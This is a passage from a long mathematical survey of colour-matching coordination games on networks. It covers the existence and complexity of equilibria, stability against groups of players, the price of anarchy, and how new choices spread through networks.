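|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | node 3 on b |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | node 1 on a |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | node 2 on c |

A node can always earn 3, and the colour that gives 0 in its row gives only 2 even with a match, so that colour is never a best response. Among the other colours, the node earns 4 by matching its predecessor, 3 from its favourite colour and 2 otherwise. These are the payoffs of the three-node game without an equilibrium, with 2 added to each. No sequence of profitable moves ends, even if groups can move together.

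Two of the hubs would have to change colour to reach a consensus, and neither can gain by doing so. The same holds when extra nodes replace the weights, so that every link has weight 1.

### Nodes with at most two incoming links

In 2016, Simon and Wojtczak conjectured that if all links have weight 1, there are no bonuses and no node has more than two incoming links, then from every starting point some sequence of profitable moves by single nodes or groups reaches a state where no such move remains. The conjecture covers all open and closed chains without weights. Apt and colleagues repeated it in 2019, reporting that extensive computer simulations seemed to support it but that their proof techniques did not easily extend to this larger class.

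The barrier argument for chains shows why two incoming links might be special. Under the conjecture's conditions, a node that matches any neighbour is already playing a best response, so only nodes with a payoff of 0 move on their own. With three incoming links, a node may leave a payoff of 1 for a payoff of 2, and the nine-node game without an equilibrium depends on such moves. The conjecture also needs all weights to be 1, because the nodes in the weighted closed chain without an equilibrium have at most two incoming links each.

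### Equilibria with prescribed colours

Sometimes an equilibrium must also meet extra conditions. For example, a phone company might ask whether the market has an equilibrium in which certain customers use its network. Simon and Wojtczak (2016), in *Constrained Pure Nash Equilibria in Polymatrix Games*, asked how hard it is to decide whether an equilibrium exists in which given nodes have given colours.

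With two colours, the question is easy if all the given nodes have the same prescribed colour, say blue. The most-blue equilibrium contains every node that is blue in any equilibrium, so it is enough to check whether the given nodes are blue in it. This takes time proportional to the size of the game. But if some nodes must be blue and others red, the question is NP-complete, even for acyclic networks without weights or bonuses. With three colours, it is NP-complete on such networks even when only one node has a prescribed colour.

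The difficulty comes from nodes without incoming links. They are indifferent between their colours, so an acyclic network can have an equilibrium for every combination of their choices, and the other nodes can compute a logical formula from those choices. Let blue stand for true and red for false. A node acts as an OR gate if it has k inputs of weight 1 and a link of weight k − 1 from a node that can only be blue. If j inputs are blue, the payoff is j + k − 1 for blue and k − j for red, so the node chooses blue exactly when at least one input is blue. If the fixed node is red instead, the node acts as an AND gate.

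These gates cannot express "not", so with two colours each variable gets two nodes, one for the variable and one for its negation. Their colours must differ, which means that an OR gate on the pair must be true and an AND gate must be false. This is why the problem requires one node to be blue and another to be red. With three colours, the inverter from the previous section works as a NOT gate, so the network can compute the whole formula and only its output node has to be true.

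Simon and Wojtczak also asked whether given nodes have given colours in *every* equilibrium. With two colours this is easy, because a node has the same colour in all equilibria if it has the same colour in the most-blue and most-red ones. With three colours the question is again hard on acyclic networks, even for a single node.

Both questions remain easy on a single ring. They are also easy, for any number of colours, on acyclic networks where all links have weight 1 and no node has more than one outgoing link. The method for these acyclic networks goes through the nodes in order and finds every colour that each node can have in some equilibrium. Simon and Wojtczak compare these networks to indirect elections, in which voters choose delegates who then choose a candidate. If nodes may have two outgoing links, the questions are as hard as on acyclic networks in general.

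### Tree-like networks

The remaining easy cases are networks of small treewidth, which are close to trees. In 2005, Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello found a method for deciding whether a graphical game on such a network has an equilibrium, and the method of Daskalakis and Papadimitriou mentioned earlier followed in 2006. Both work through the network piece by piece, tracking the choices of each node and all its neighbours to determine whether the node will want to switch. If each player has at most α options and Δ neighbours, and the treewidth is tw, the running time grows as α^((Δ+1)·tw).

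In 2015, Antonis Thomas and Jan van Leeuwen published a method that seemed to remove Δ from this exponent. Lampis and Lu (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited*, showed that the method is wrong. For each player in the current piece, it records the best response to the neighbours already processed, but that response may change once the remaining neighbours have chosen. Lampis and Lu also proved that no method of this kind can exist, even with two options per player, unless a standard assumption of complexity theory fails.

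They reduced the exponent to ⌊2Δ/3 + 1⌋·tw, where the brackets mean rounding down. For each node, their method first tracks the neighbours it has processed, then switches to tracking those still to come. It times the switch so that, except during the switch itself, it never tracks more than two thirds of the node's neighbours. With three options, six neighbours and treewidth 2, the main factor falls from 3¹⁴, about 4.8 million, to 3¹⁰, about 59,000.

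These methods work for colour matching, since a coordination game on a graph is a graphical game, with Δ as the largest number of incoming links. The hardness proofs of Lampis and Lu do not apply to colour matching, because they use players who want to differ from others and payoff tables that can express any rule. Their hardness result for two options cannot hold for colour matching, because an equilibrium always exists with two colours.

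In a colour-matching game, checking a node's choice requires only the number of its neighbours with each colour, not which neighbours have it. With l colours and links of weight 1, each node has at most (Δ + 1)^l possible combinations of counts. The running time is therefore polynomial for a fixed treewidth and number of colours, however many neighbours the nodes have.

With large weights there can be too many different totals, and the question becomes NP-complete even at treewidth 2. The proof uses the problem from the previous section of splitting whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Suppose the sum S is even, since otherwise no such split exists. Each number becomes a node that can choose p or q and has a link of that weight to a node Y. Node Y can choose p, q or d and has a bonus of S/2 for d. This makes d a best choice for Y only if p and q each have a total weight of S/2,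 which means that the numbers split evenly. Node 1 of the three-node game gets d as an extra choice and a link of weight 4 from Y. If Y chooses d, node 1 also chooses d and the other two nodes have stable choices. If not, the three nodes have no equilibrium. The game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the numbers can be split evenly. Its network is a star attached to a triangle, which has treewidth 2.

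## Stability against groups, and how poor an equilibrium can be

A network with two-way links always has an equilibrium, but it can be a very poor one. The earlier example of two linked nodes extends to any network. Suppose every node can choose between a private colour, which no other node has on its list, and a colour c that all nodes share. If every node picks its private colour, the result is an equilibrium in which each node earns 0. If all nodes pick c instead, every link matches and the total payoff is 2|E|.

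The *price of anarchy* measures this gap as the total payoff of the best outcome divided by that of the worst equilibrium. Here it is 2|E|/0, which counts as infinite. In their work on two-way links, Apt and colleagues point out that such colour lists exist for any network with at least one link.

The price of anarchy can be infinite only if the game has enough colours. The *chromatic number* of a network is the smallest number of colours needed to give linked nodes different colours. If a game has fewer colours than this, at least one link always matches, so the total payoff is never 0 and the price of anarchy is finite. Kleer and Schäfer (2020) show in *Topological Price of Anarchy Bounds for Clustering Games on Networks* that the price of anarchy can be infinite if the game has at least one colour more than the chromatic number. They colour the network so that linked nodes differ, then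 let each node choose between its colour and one extra colour that all nodes share. On a tree, three colours are enough for this construction.

Equilibria are less poor if every node can choose every colour. With l colours and no bonuses, at least 1/l of a node's neighbours share some colour, so in an equilibrium the node matches at least that many, and the price of anarchy is at most l. Kleer and Schäfer also give a bound of 1 + 2ρ, which does not depend on the number of colours. Here ρ is the largest number of links per node in any part of the network. On planar networks ρ is below 3, so the price of anarchy is below 7.

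The loss can still be large on dense networks. *Approximate Equilibrium and Incentivizing Social Coordination* (Anshelevich and Sekar, 2014) gives the example of firms that each have a different favourite location. A firm earns 1 for being at its favourite and 1 for every other firm in the same place. If ten firms all stay at their favourites, their total payoff is 10, and none can gain by moving alone. If all ten go to the same firm's favourite, the total is 91.

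In both examples, two players could escape by moving together. This is a reason to look for k-equilibria, which are stable against groups of at most k players, and strong equilibria, which are stable against groups of any size.

### How a group's move changes the total payoff

For now, all links have weight 1 and there are no bonuses. When a single node moves, the number of matching links M rises by exactly what the node gains. When a group moves, M may rise by less than the members gain in total, and it may even fall, because a new match between two members adds 1 to the payoff of each but only 1 to M.

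Let g be the sum of the members' gains, and let m and m′ be the numbers of matching links inside the group before and after the move. Then

change in M = g − (m′ − m).

To prove this, let r be the change in the number of matching links between the group and the rest of the network. Each matching link inside the group adds two to the members' total payoff, and each matching link to the outside adds one, so g = 2(m′ − m) + r. Links between two outsiders do not change, so M changes by (m′ − m) + r, which equals g − (m′ − m).

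Apt and colleagues use this equation to show that a group's move always raises M if the group contains no cycle (a closed loop of links). Every member gains at least 1 from the move, so g is at least the number of members. M can therefore fail to rise only if the number of matching links inside the group grows by at least the number of members. This is impossible in a group without a cycle, because it has fewer links than members.

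If M does not rise, the group must contain a cycle on which no link matched before the move and every link matches afterwards. Otherwise, the newly matched links within the group would contain no cycle, so there would be fewer of them than members, and M would rise.

A group whose links form many cycles can greatly reduce the total payoff by switching colours together. Take five nodes, all linked to one another. Each can choose a private colour or a shared colour x, and each has three other neighbours that can only choose its private colour. If the five choose their private colours, they earn 3 each. If they all switch to x, they earn 4 each, but the total payoff falls from 30 to 20. The switch creates 10 matching links within the group and breaks 15 with the neighbours outside it.

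The same accounting applies to nodes that prefer to differ from their neighbours. Gogoi (2026), in *Social Optimality Does Not Imply Coalitional Stability in Unweighted Max-k-Cut Games*, uses it to study colourings with the most mismatching links possible. With two colours, all such colourings are strong equilibria. Other researchers had conjectured that this also holds with more colours, but Gogoi constructed a counterexample for every number of colours above two. In it, 16 nodes each gain 1 by switching colours together. They remove 16 matching links among themselves, while the total number of mismatching links in the network stays the same. It is still unknown whether every game of this kind has a strong equilibrium.

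### Networks that always have a strong equilibrium

Two nodes cannot form a cycle, so every profitable move by one node or by a pair raises M by at least 1. Every coordination game with two-way links of weight 1 therefore has a 2-equilibrium, and the nodes reach one after at most |E| such moves. A computer can find one quickly because it only has to check single nodes and linked pairs.

In the following cases, every sequence of profitable group moves ends, whatever the size of the groups, so a strong equilibrium exists:

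- **Networks without cycles.** Every group move raises M. The network may even contain cycles, as long as no colour is open to all the nodes of any cycle, since the links of such a cycle can never all match.
- **Two colours.** Every group move raises M, for the reason given in the section on two colours. Strong equilibria also exist with one-way links, as the two-phase procedure shows.
- **At most one cycle in each connected part of the network.** A group within one part has at most as many links as members, so M cannot fall. If M stays the same, the cycle in that part has gone from no matching links to all matching. Each move therefore raises either M or, with M unchanged, the number of fully matching cycles.
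- **Complete graphs.** Nodes with the same colour earn the same payoff. Among the nodes that lose when a group moves, take one that had the highest payoff before. It lost because some member of the group left its colour, and that member had the same payoff and now has more. If the payoffs are listed from highest to lowest, the list therefore moves forward in dictionary order with every group move.

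A triangle shows why the third case needs its second criterion. Suppose each of its nodes can choose a private colour or a shared colour, and has one extra neighbour that can only choose the node's private colour. If all three nodes switch from their private colours to the shared one, each of their payoffs rises from 1 to 2, but M stays at 3.

In the first three cases, stability does not require giving up the highest total payoff. Without cycles or with two colours, every colouring that achieves this payoff is a strong equilibrium. With one cycle per part, at least one of them is.

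This makes a strong equilibrium easy to compute on a tree. Starting from the leaves, the algorithm finds, for each node and each colour on its list, the largest number of links that can match in the branch below if the node takes that colour. It then picks the best colour for the root and works back down to colour the other nodes. When each connected part of the graph has one cycle, the method is similar, but it must break ties in favour of colourings in which every link on the cycle matches.

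If no two cycles share a link, Apt and colleagues prove that at least a 3-equilibrium exists. In general, even that is not guaranteed.

### Ten nodes without a 3-equilibrium

Apt and colleagues built a counterexample from an octahedron. Nodes 1 and 2 are the top and bottom corners. Nodes 3, 4, 5 and 6 form a ring around the middle, and each is linked to both node 1 and node 2. Each ring node also has one extra neighbour that can choose only one colour.

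| Node | Colour list | Colour of the extra neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a, c} | none |
| 2 | {b, d} | none |
| 3 | {a, d} | a |
| 4 | {a, b} | b |
| 5 | {b, c} | c |
| 6 | {c, d} | d |

Each colour is available to exactly three corners, which form a face: 1, 3 and 4 for a; 2, 4 and 5 for b; 1, 5 and 6 for c; and 2, 3 and 6 for d. Any two of these faces share a corner, so at most one face can have all three corners choose its colour.

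If none of the four faces matches fully, some node can gain by switching alone. Otherwise one face matches, and because the four colours play the same role, it is enough to look at the case where nodes 1, 3 and 4 all have a. The other three corners then have eight possible combinations of colours:

| Node 2 | Node 5 | Node 6 | Who can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | b | c or d | node 4, by switching to b |
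| d | b | c or d | node 5, by switching to c |
| b | c | d | node 2, by switching to d |
| d | c | c | node 6, by switching to d |
| b | c | c | nodes 2 and 6, by switching to d together |
| d | c | d | nodes 2, 4 and 5, by switching to b together |

In the last row, node 2 matches only node 6, node 4 matches nodes 1 and 3, and node 5 matches only its extra neighbour, so their payoffs are 1, 2 and 1. If all three switch to b, each matches the other two, and node 4 also matches its extra neighbour, so their payoffs become 2, 3 and 2. No single node or pair can gain by switching from the colouring in the last row, so it is a 2-equilibrium. But in every colouring some group of three can gain by switching, so the game has no 3-equilibrium.

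The move also leads straight to another 2-equilibrium of the same form, in which the b face matches instead of the a face. The groups can then go round in a circle:

| Colours of nodes 1 to 6 | Payoffs of nodes 1 to 6 | Group that can gain |
|---|---|---|
| (a,d,a,a,c,d) | 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2 | 2, 4 and 5, by switching to b |
| (a,b,a,b,b,d) | 1, 2, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 5 and 6, by switching to c |
| (c,b,a,b,c,c) | 2, 1, 1, 2, 3, 2 | 2, 3 and 6, by switching to d |
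| (c,d,d,b,c,d) | 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 and 4, by switching to a |

These four colourings are the game's only 2-equilibria. M is 7 in all of them, as the equation for group moves predicts, because three members gain 1 each and the cycle they form gains three matching links.

Apt and colleagues give an eight-node game that has a 4-equilibrium but no 5-equilibrium. They leave open for which other values of k a game can have a k-equilibrium but no (k+1)-equilibrium.

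*Graphical One-Sided Markets with Exchange Costs* (Ishizuka, 2023) translates coordination games into markets in which people value items partly for how they relate to their friends' items. Each node becomes a trader with several stand-ins, who hold the items for the node's other colours, and a node changes colour by swapping items with a stand-in. When three nodes change colour together, six traders take part, so the octahedron game becomes a market in which no allocation is stable against groups of six.

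### Checking whether a group can gain

A network of 100 nodes has about 10^30 possible groups, and each could switch to many combinations of colours. To check stability, it is enough to consider connected groups whose members all switch to the same colour. Suppose some group can gain by switching, and let x be the new colour of any one member. Now suppose that only this member and those connected to it by a path of members switching to x make the move, while everyone else keeps their old colour. The members who still switch lose none of the matches they would have had in the larger move, so they still gain.

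If k is fixed, checking whether a given colouring is a k-equilibrium takes polynomial time, because there are at most about n^k groups of up to k nodes and each needs one test per colour.

It is also easy to check whether a colouring is a strong equilibrium, using the pruning method that earlier found groups of red nodes that would gain by turning blue. With more colours, the method runs once for each colour x. It starts with all nodes that can choose x but have another colour, and keeps removing those that would not gain if all the remaining nodes switched to x together. If no nodes remain for any colour, the colouring is a strong equilibrium. Rahn and Schäfer prove that the method also works with weights and bonuses.

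For example, take a ring of ten nodes, each with a private colour, a shared colour y, and one extra neighbour that can only choose that private colour. All ring nodes choose their private colours and earn 1. Pruning for y starts with all ten. Each would earn 2, so nobody drops out, and all ten can gain by switching together. If node 1 has a second extra neighbour of the same kind, it already earns 2, so it drops out first. Its neighbours on the ring would then earn only 1, so they drop out too, and so on until none is left, which makes the colouring a strong equilibrium.

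Checking a colouring is much harder when k is part of the input, rather than fixed in advance or equal to n. Apt and colleagues prove that this problem is *co-NP-complete*. Co-NP contains the yes-or-no questions whose *no* answers have evidence that can be checked quickly. Here, that evidence is a group of at most k nodes that can gain. The co-NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

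The proof uses the problem of deciding whether a network contains a clique of k nodes, where k is at least 2. Each node v can choose between two colours, a private colour and a shared colour y. It also gets k − 2 extra neighbours that can only choose v's private colour. When all nodes choose their private colours, each original node earns k − 2. To gain by switching to y, a node must match at least k − 1 others. All members of a group of at most k nodes can therefore gain only if the group has exactly k members, each linked to all the others. So the colouring is a k-equilibrium exactly when the network has no clique of k nodes.

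Pruning finds the largest group that can gain, so it does not help determine whether a small one can. In the first version of the ring example, all ten nodes can gain together, but no smaller group can, because it would include a node with at most one neighbour in the group. The colouring is therefore a 9-equilibrium but not a strong equilibrium.

### Weighted links

With weights, even a 2-equilibrium may not exist. The three-node game from the section on one-way links shows this if its three links become two-way. The links keep their weight of 2, and nodes 1, 2 and 3 keep their bonuses of 1 for a, c and b. The game now has a potential and therefore an equilibrium. One is (a,a,b), in which the nodes earn 3, 2 and 1.

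In the colouring (a,a,b), nodes 2 and 3 can gain by switching to c together. Node 2 then earns 3, from the match and its bonus, and node 3 earns 2. In the new colouring (a,c,c), node 1 earns only its bonus. Nodes 3 and 1 can now gain by switching to b together, and after that nodes 1 and 2 can gain by switching to a, which brings back (a,a,b). In every other colouring some node can gain alone, so the game has no 2-equilibrium. The network has only one cycle, and such networks always have a strong equilibrium when all weights are 1.

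Rahn and Schäfer constructed a game of this kind to find out how far it is from being stable. They call a colouring an *α-approximate k-equilibrium* if no group of at most k nodes can move and increase every member's payoff by more than a factor of α. If the links of the triangle have weight w, one member of each moving pair raises its payoff from 1 to w, a factor of w, and the other from w to w + 1, a factor of (w + 1)/w. The smaller factor is largest when the two are equal, which happens when w is the golden ratio, about 1.618. The game then has no α-approximate 2-equilibrium for any α below the golden ratio.

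For α = 2, approximate equilibria always exist, even for groups of any size. Let P be the total payoff of a group, and let R be the part of it that comes from links to outsiders. The outsiders get the same amount R from these links. If every member more than doubles its payoff, the group's total P′ after the move is greater than 2P. The total payoff of the network therefore changes by

(P′ + R′) − (P + R) > P − R + R′ ≥ 0,

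because R is part of P. Every such move raises the total payoff, so the moves must end. The proof works for all network coordination games without negative payoffs, including those with bonuses.

Rahn and Schäfer show that, with general payoff tables and any approximation factor below 2, group moves can cycle. This doesn't rule out approximate equilibria, since a game can have one that the cycle never reaches.

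Deciding whether a game with weighted links has a k-equilibrium is NP-complete for every fixed k of at least 2, and the same is true of strong equilibria. Rahn and Schäfer's proof starts from a known NP-complete problem, which is to decide whether a network with n nodes has a maximal matching of at most q links. A matching is a set of links that share no nodes, and it is *maximal* if no further link can be added to it.

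The construction gives each link of the network its own colour, available only to the two nodes at its ends, so the links whose ends choose the same colour always form a matching. It also adds n − 2q copies of a small gadget that is unstable unless one of its nodes chooses the same colour as a node of the original network. In a 2-equilibrium, at least n − 2q original nodes must therefore stabilize gadgets, which leaves at most 2q for the matching. The matching must also be maximal, because two linked nodes outside it would switch to their link's colour together. Any larger group that could gain would contain a connected group switching to one colour, and in this game such groups have only two members. Every 2-equilibrium is therefore also a strong equilibrium, so the proof covers all group sizes.

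Weighted trees always have a strong equilibrium. To find one, Rahn and Schäfer imagine the nodes choosing in turn from the root, each predicting how the nodes below it will respond. Working back from the leaves gives each node's best choice, and together these choices are a strong equilibrium of the original game, in which all nodes choose at once.

This method can fail for general payoff tables. Suppose two players can each cooperate or act selfishly, and each gets a bonus of 3 for acting selfishly. Their link pays both of them 4 if both cooperate, 2 if only the second does, and 0 if the second acts selfishly. If the first player chooses first, it cooperates, because the second then cooperates too and both earn 4. But if the first player could choose again afterwards, it would act selfishly and earn 5.

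Anshelevich and Sekar prove that games with weights and bonuses always have a 2-approximate strong equilibrium if every node can choose every colour, even when a match is worth more to one end of a link than to the other. These games also have a 1.618-approximate equilibrium for moves by single nodes, and both equilibria can be found quickly. No such guarantee is possible for one-way links with colour lists. If the links of the one-way three-node game have weight w instead of 2, every colouring leaves some node able to raise its payoff from 1 to w or from 0 to 1. The game therefore has no α-approximate equilibrium for any α below w, however large w is.

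Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, guarantee existence in another way. They let a mediator draw the players' choices at random from a joint plan, and look for the plan that minimizes the largest average gain per member that any group could get by deviating. Such a plan always exists, even if the minimum is not 0. Their algorithm takes time exponential in the treewidth of a network that links two players whenever both affect the same player's payoff. In a coordination game, this means adding a link between any two nodes with a common neighbour, so a star, which is a tree, becomes a complete graph and the algorithm becomes slow.

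### How much stability against groups improves the outcome

Stability against groups limits how poor an equilibrium can be. With weights of 1 and no bonuses, Apt and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy for k-equilibria is at most 2(n − 1)/(k − 1), for any k from 2 to n. They also give examples where the ratio is 2(n − 1)/(k − 1) − 1, so the bound is within 1 of the best possible. For strong equilibria, the price of anarchy is exactly 2.

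| Largest group that may move (k) | Price of anarchy with 100 nodes |
|---|---|
| 1 | infinite |
| 2 | between 197 and 198 |
| 10 | between 21 and 22 |
| 34 | between 5 and 6 |
| 100 | 2 |

The proof of the upper limit compares a k-equilibrium s with a best colouring t. Take any group of k nodes and imagine that they all switch to their colours in t. At least one member v would not gain. After the switch, v would match at least those members that it matches in t, so its payoff in s must be at least that number. Now set v aside and repeat the argument with the remaining k − 1 nodes, and so on until none is left. This counts each link inside the group that matches in t exactly once, at the end that leaves first. Therefore

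the number of links inside the group that match in t ≤ the group's total payoff in s.

Now suppose the group is drawn at random from all groups of k nodes. It contains a given node with probability k/n, and both ends of a given link with probability k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)). Averaging both sides of the inequality gives

k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)) × M(t) ≤ (k/n) × the total payoff of s.

The total payoff of t is 2M(t), so it is at most 2(n − 1)/(k − 1) times the total payoff of s.

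The example for the lower bound has k central nodes, linked to one another and to all n − k outer nodes. Outer nodes have no links to one another. Central nodes can choose a or c, and outer nodes b or c. If everyone chooses c, all links match. If the central nodes choose a and the outer nodes b, only the links between central nodes match, and each central node earns k − 1. A central node then gains by switching to c only if at least k other nodes switch with it, and an outer node gains only if a central node switches too. No group of k or fewer nodes can therefore make all its members better off, so this colouring is a k-equilibrium. With n = 100 and k = 10, the total payoff is 1,890 when everyone chooses c and 90 in this equilibrium, a ratio of 21.

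The ring of four nodes shows that even a strong equilibrium can have only half the maximum total payoff. Suppose node 4 can choose only a, and the others can choose a or b. The colouring (b,b,b,a) has a total payoff of 4, against 8 for (a,a,a,a). It is still strong, because node 2 already matches both its neighbours and can't gain by switching. If node 2 keeps b, nodes 1 and 3 would each lose one match and gain one by switching to a.

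For games with weights, bonuses and general payoff tables, Rahn and Schäfer prove that the best total payoff is at most 2α(n − 1)/(k − 1) times that of any α-approximate k-equilibrium. These games always have a 2-approximate strong equilibrium, and every such equilibrium has at least a quarter of the best total payoff.

The number of nodes matters less if no node has many neighbours. Kleer and Schäfer show that for any k of at least 2, the price of anarchy is at most 2Δ, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours. The reason is simple when all weights are 1. If a link matches in the best colouring, its two ends have a colour in common, so they cannot both earn 0 in a 2-equilibrium. Otherwise they could both switch to that colour and earn at least 1 each. Every such link therefore has an end that earns at least 1 in the 2-equilibrium. Each of these ends has at most Δ links, so M for the best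 colouring is at most Δ times the total payoff of the 2-equilibrium.

On sparse random networks, in which the average number of neighbours stays constant as the network grows, the price of anarchy for a fixed k of at least 2 grows only about as fast as ln n/ln ln n. If the colour lists are also random, so that any two nodes have at least a fixed chance of sharing a colour, the price of anarchy stays below a constant. On dense random networks it can still grow in proportion to n.

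### Fixing the colours of some nodes

A coordinator who cannot get large groups to move together may still be able to influence a few nodes. Dividing the value of each match differently between its two ends does not work. Rahn and Schäfer note that if all nodes have private colours, no single move can create a match, so the division makes no difference.

Temporarily fixing some nodes' colours works better. Suppose the coordinator has a target colouring t and can fix k of the n nodes. Rahn and Schäfer choose the k nodes with the highest payoffs in t, give them their colours in t, and let the other nodes move until none can gain. The total payoff is then at least k/n of the total in t, whichever equilibrium the other nodes reach.

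In the proof, each free node can choose its colour in t. It would then match at least the fixed neighbours that it matches in t, so in an equilibrium its payoff is at least what those matches give. Each fixed node also matches every other fixed node that it matches in t. Summed over all nodes, these matches equal the fixed nodes' total payoff in t. The fixed nodes are the k nodes with the highest payoffs in t, so they receive at least k/n of the total payoff in t.

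No method can guarantee more in general. Suppose five nodes are all linked to one another, the colours are a and b, and the target is for everyone to choose a, with a total payoff of 20. If the coordinator fixes two nodes on a, the other three may all choose b. Each of these three then earns 2, and would still earn 2 by switching to a. The total payoff is 8, two fifths of the target's.

The total payoff may rise once the coordinator releases the fixed nodes. In this example, they earn 1 each and would earn 3 with b, so both switch, and the network reaches consensus on b with a total payoff of 20. Without bonuses, releasing the nodes can never lower the total, because each profitable move by a single node raises it. With bonuses, a selfish move can lower the total, as in the earlier example of a node with a bonus of 3, so Rahn and Schäfer are incorrect in saying that the same result holds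 for these games.

The coordinator also needs a target colouring with a high total payoff. Anshelevich and Sekar note that finding the colouring with the highest total is NP-hard when there are bonuses and three or more colours. For games where payoffs come only from matches, a known method quickly finds a colouring with at least half the highest total. Using that colouring as the target guarantees k/(2n) of the highest total payoff.

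It is also NP-hard to find the smallest number of nodes to fix to guarantee a given total. Rahn and Schäfer prove this with the *vertex cover* problem, which asks for the smallest set of nodes that touches every link. They place a new node in the middle of each link. Each original node can choose a private colour or a colour c_v that it shares with the new nodes on its links. Each new node can choose the shared colours of the two nodes it lies between, or a further colour that gives it no matches. If all original nodes start with their private colours, a new node gets a match only if someone fixes a node on one of its two shared colours. Guaranteeing every new node a match therefore takes as many fixed nodes as the smallest vertex cover has.

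Payments can also stabilize the best outcome, so that no single node gains by leaving it. Anshelevich and Sekar study how large these payments must be when every node can choose every colour. They first compute a 2-approximate equilibrium. If its total payoff is a share ρ of the best possible total, payments worth at most the same share are enough to stabilize the best outcome. Small payments are therefore enough when the approximate equilibrium is poor, and when ρ is high, the approximate equilibrium is already a good outcome.

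## What the games show about agents on networks

In most of the games in this section, links are two-way and every node can choose every colour. Every consensus is then an equilibrium, so at least one always exists. The remaining questions are which equilibrium the people, firms or programs on the network reach and how long they take.

### How a new colour spreads

Suppose every node has an old colour and a few nodes then adopt a new one. Morris asks when best responses alone will spread the new colour to all the others. His networks are infinite, with a limit on the number of neighbours per node, so "a few" can mean any finite number.

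Let u(x, y) be the payoff from a link to a node that picks x when its neighbour picks y, with 0 for the old colour and 1 for the new one. The new colour is a best response when at least a share q of a node's neighbours have it, where

q = [u(0,0) − u(1,0)] / [u(0,0) − u(1,0) + u(1,1) − u(0,1)].

If a match is worth 1 on the old colour and v on the new one, and a mismatch is worth nothing, then q = 1/(1 + v). For example, if v = 1.5, q is 0.4. The *contagion threshold* of a network is the largest q at which the new colour can spread from some finite group to every node. Morris assumes that nodes choose the new colour when they are indifferent.

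On an infinite line, each node has one neighbour on either side. Suppose nodes 0 and 1 adopt a new colour with v = 1.5. Each has one neighbour of each colour, so it earns 1.5 and would earn 1 by going back. Nodes −1 and 2 also have one neighbour of each colour, so they switch. Nodes −2 and 3 follow, and the new colour advances by one node on each side per round. On a ring of 100 nodes, it would reach every node in 49 rounds. If v were 0.9, nodes −1 and 2 would not switch, and nodes 0 and 1 would go back to the old colour. The cutoff is v = 1, so the threshold is ½.

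Two neighbouring nodes have to adopt the new colour together, because a lone adopter matches nobody. If all nodes respond at once, a lone adopter switches back to the old colour just as its two neighbours switch to the new one, and the new colour never spreads to the whole line.

| Network | Neighbours per node | Contagion threshold | Smallest v that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| line | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
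| square grid | 4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| square grid with diagonal links | 8 | 3/8 | 5/3 |
| three-dimensional grid | 6 | 1/6 | 5 |
| line of fully linked groups of m nodes, each node linked to one node in either adjacent group | m + 1 | 1/(m + 1) | m |
| hierarchy in which each node has m subordinates | m + 1 (the top node has m) | 1/(m + 1) | m |

Morris gives two ways to calculate a threshold. The first is to look for obstacles, which Morris proves can only be cohesive groups, here groups with the old colour in which each member has more than a share 1 − q of its neighbours inside the group. The second is to number the nodes so that, from some point on, each has at least a share p of its neighbours among lower numbers. If this is possible, the threshold is at least p. On the line, with the order 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on, every node except 0 has one lower-numbered neighbour out of two, so the threshold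 is at least 1/2.

No network has a threshold above ½. If each new adopter needed more than half of its neighbours to have adopted already, every adoption would remove more links between adopters and non-adopters than it added. A finite starting group has finitely many such links, so adoption would stop before reaching all of the infinitely many nodes.

Thresholds are close to ½ when the number of nodes within k steps of any starting group grows more slowly than exponentially in k, and nodes far from the start all have roughly the same share of their neighbours on the side nearer to it. The square grid meets the first condition but not the second, because a node at the corner of the advancing area has only one of its four neighbours behind it. Contagion can still occur when growth is exponential. Morris combines a line in which each node knows the r nearest nodes on either side with a hierarchy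 in which each has m subordinates. The threshold is at least r/(2r + m + 1), which is 0.47 for r = 50 and m = 5, even though the number of nodes within reach grows about fivefold with each step.

A low threshold lets different colours coexist. Under the first of the two conditions, a divided equilibrium exists for every q from the threshold ξ to 1 − ξ. On the square grid, one exists whenever neither colour is worth more than three times as much as the other.

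The order in which nodes respond makes no difference to these results, except when q exactly equals the threshold. The starting colours matter more. On a square grid, a new colour with v = 1.5 cannot spread from any finite group. But Lee and Valentinyi proved in *Interactive contagion* that if every node starts with the new colour independently with some fixed probability, however small, a large enough grid ends up entirely in that colour. Such a grid will by chance contain the patches from which the colour can grow.

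### Occasional errors and the speed of change

Errors can also take a network out of an equilibrium. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, let nodes revise their colours one at a time, at random moments. A node with d neighbours picks the new colour with probability

1/(1 + e^(−2βK)), where K = (neighbours with the new colour) − (neighbours with the old colour) + (1 − 2q)d.

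K is positive exactly when the new colour gives a higher payoff. Errors are rarer when β is larger, and also when they reduce the agent's payoff by more.

Under this rule, the share of time the network spends in a colouring grows exponentially with the colouring's potential. If each node on the ring of four with equally good colours picks a colour with probability proportional to e^(2 × payoff), a node with two blue neighbours picks red about 1.8% of the time. In the long run, the ring is in one of its two consensuses 90% of the time and in one of its four divided equilibria 3% of the time.

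If the new colour is worth more, consensus on it has the highest potential, so the network spends most of its time there whatever its shape. Economists call this colour *risk-dominant*, because a node that expects each neighbour to pick either colour with equal probability would choose it. So when there are several equilibria, errors determine which one prevails in the long run.

Play may take a very long time to reach its long-run outcome. In 1993, Glenn Ellison compared a ring with a complete network, in which everyone interacts with everyone else, assuming that errors are equally likely however much payoff the player loses. With q = 0.4 and 100 players, two neighbours on the ring who err together are enough to start the spread of the better choice. In the complete network, about 40 players have to err at nearly the same time. Ellison concluded that the outcome in the complete network depends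 on history, while on the ring the better choice takes over quickly.

Montanari and Saberi generalize this comparison. For any order in which the nodes could adopt the new colour one at a time, the barrier is the highest value, over all stages, of the number of links between adopters and non-adopters minus (1 − 2q)d for every adopter. The barrier Γ of the network is the lowest barrier over all orders. When errors are rare, the expected wait grows as e^(2βΓ), but if some part of the network is slower than the whole, Γ has to be the barrier of the slowest part.

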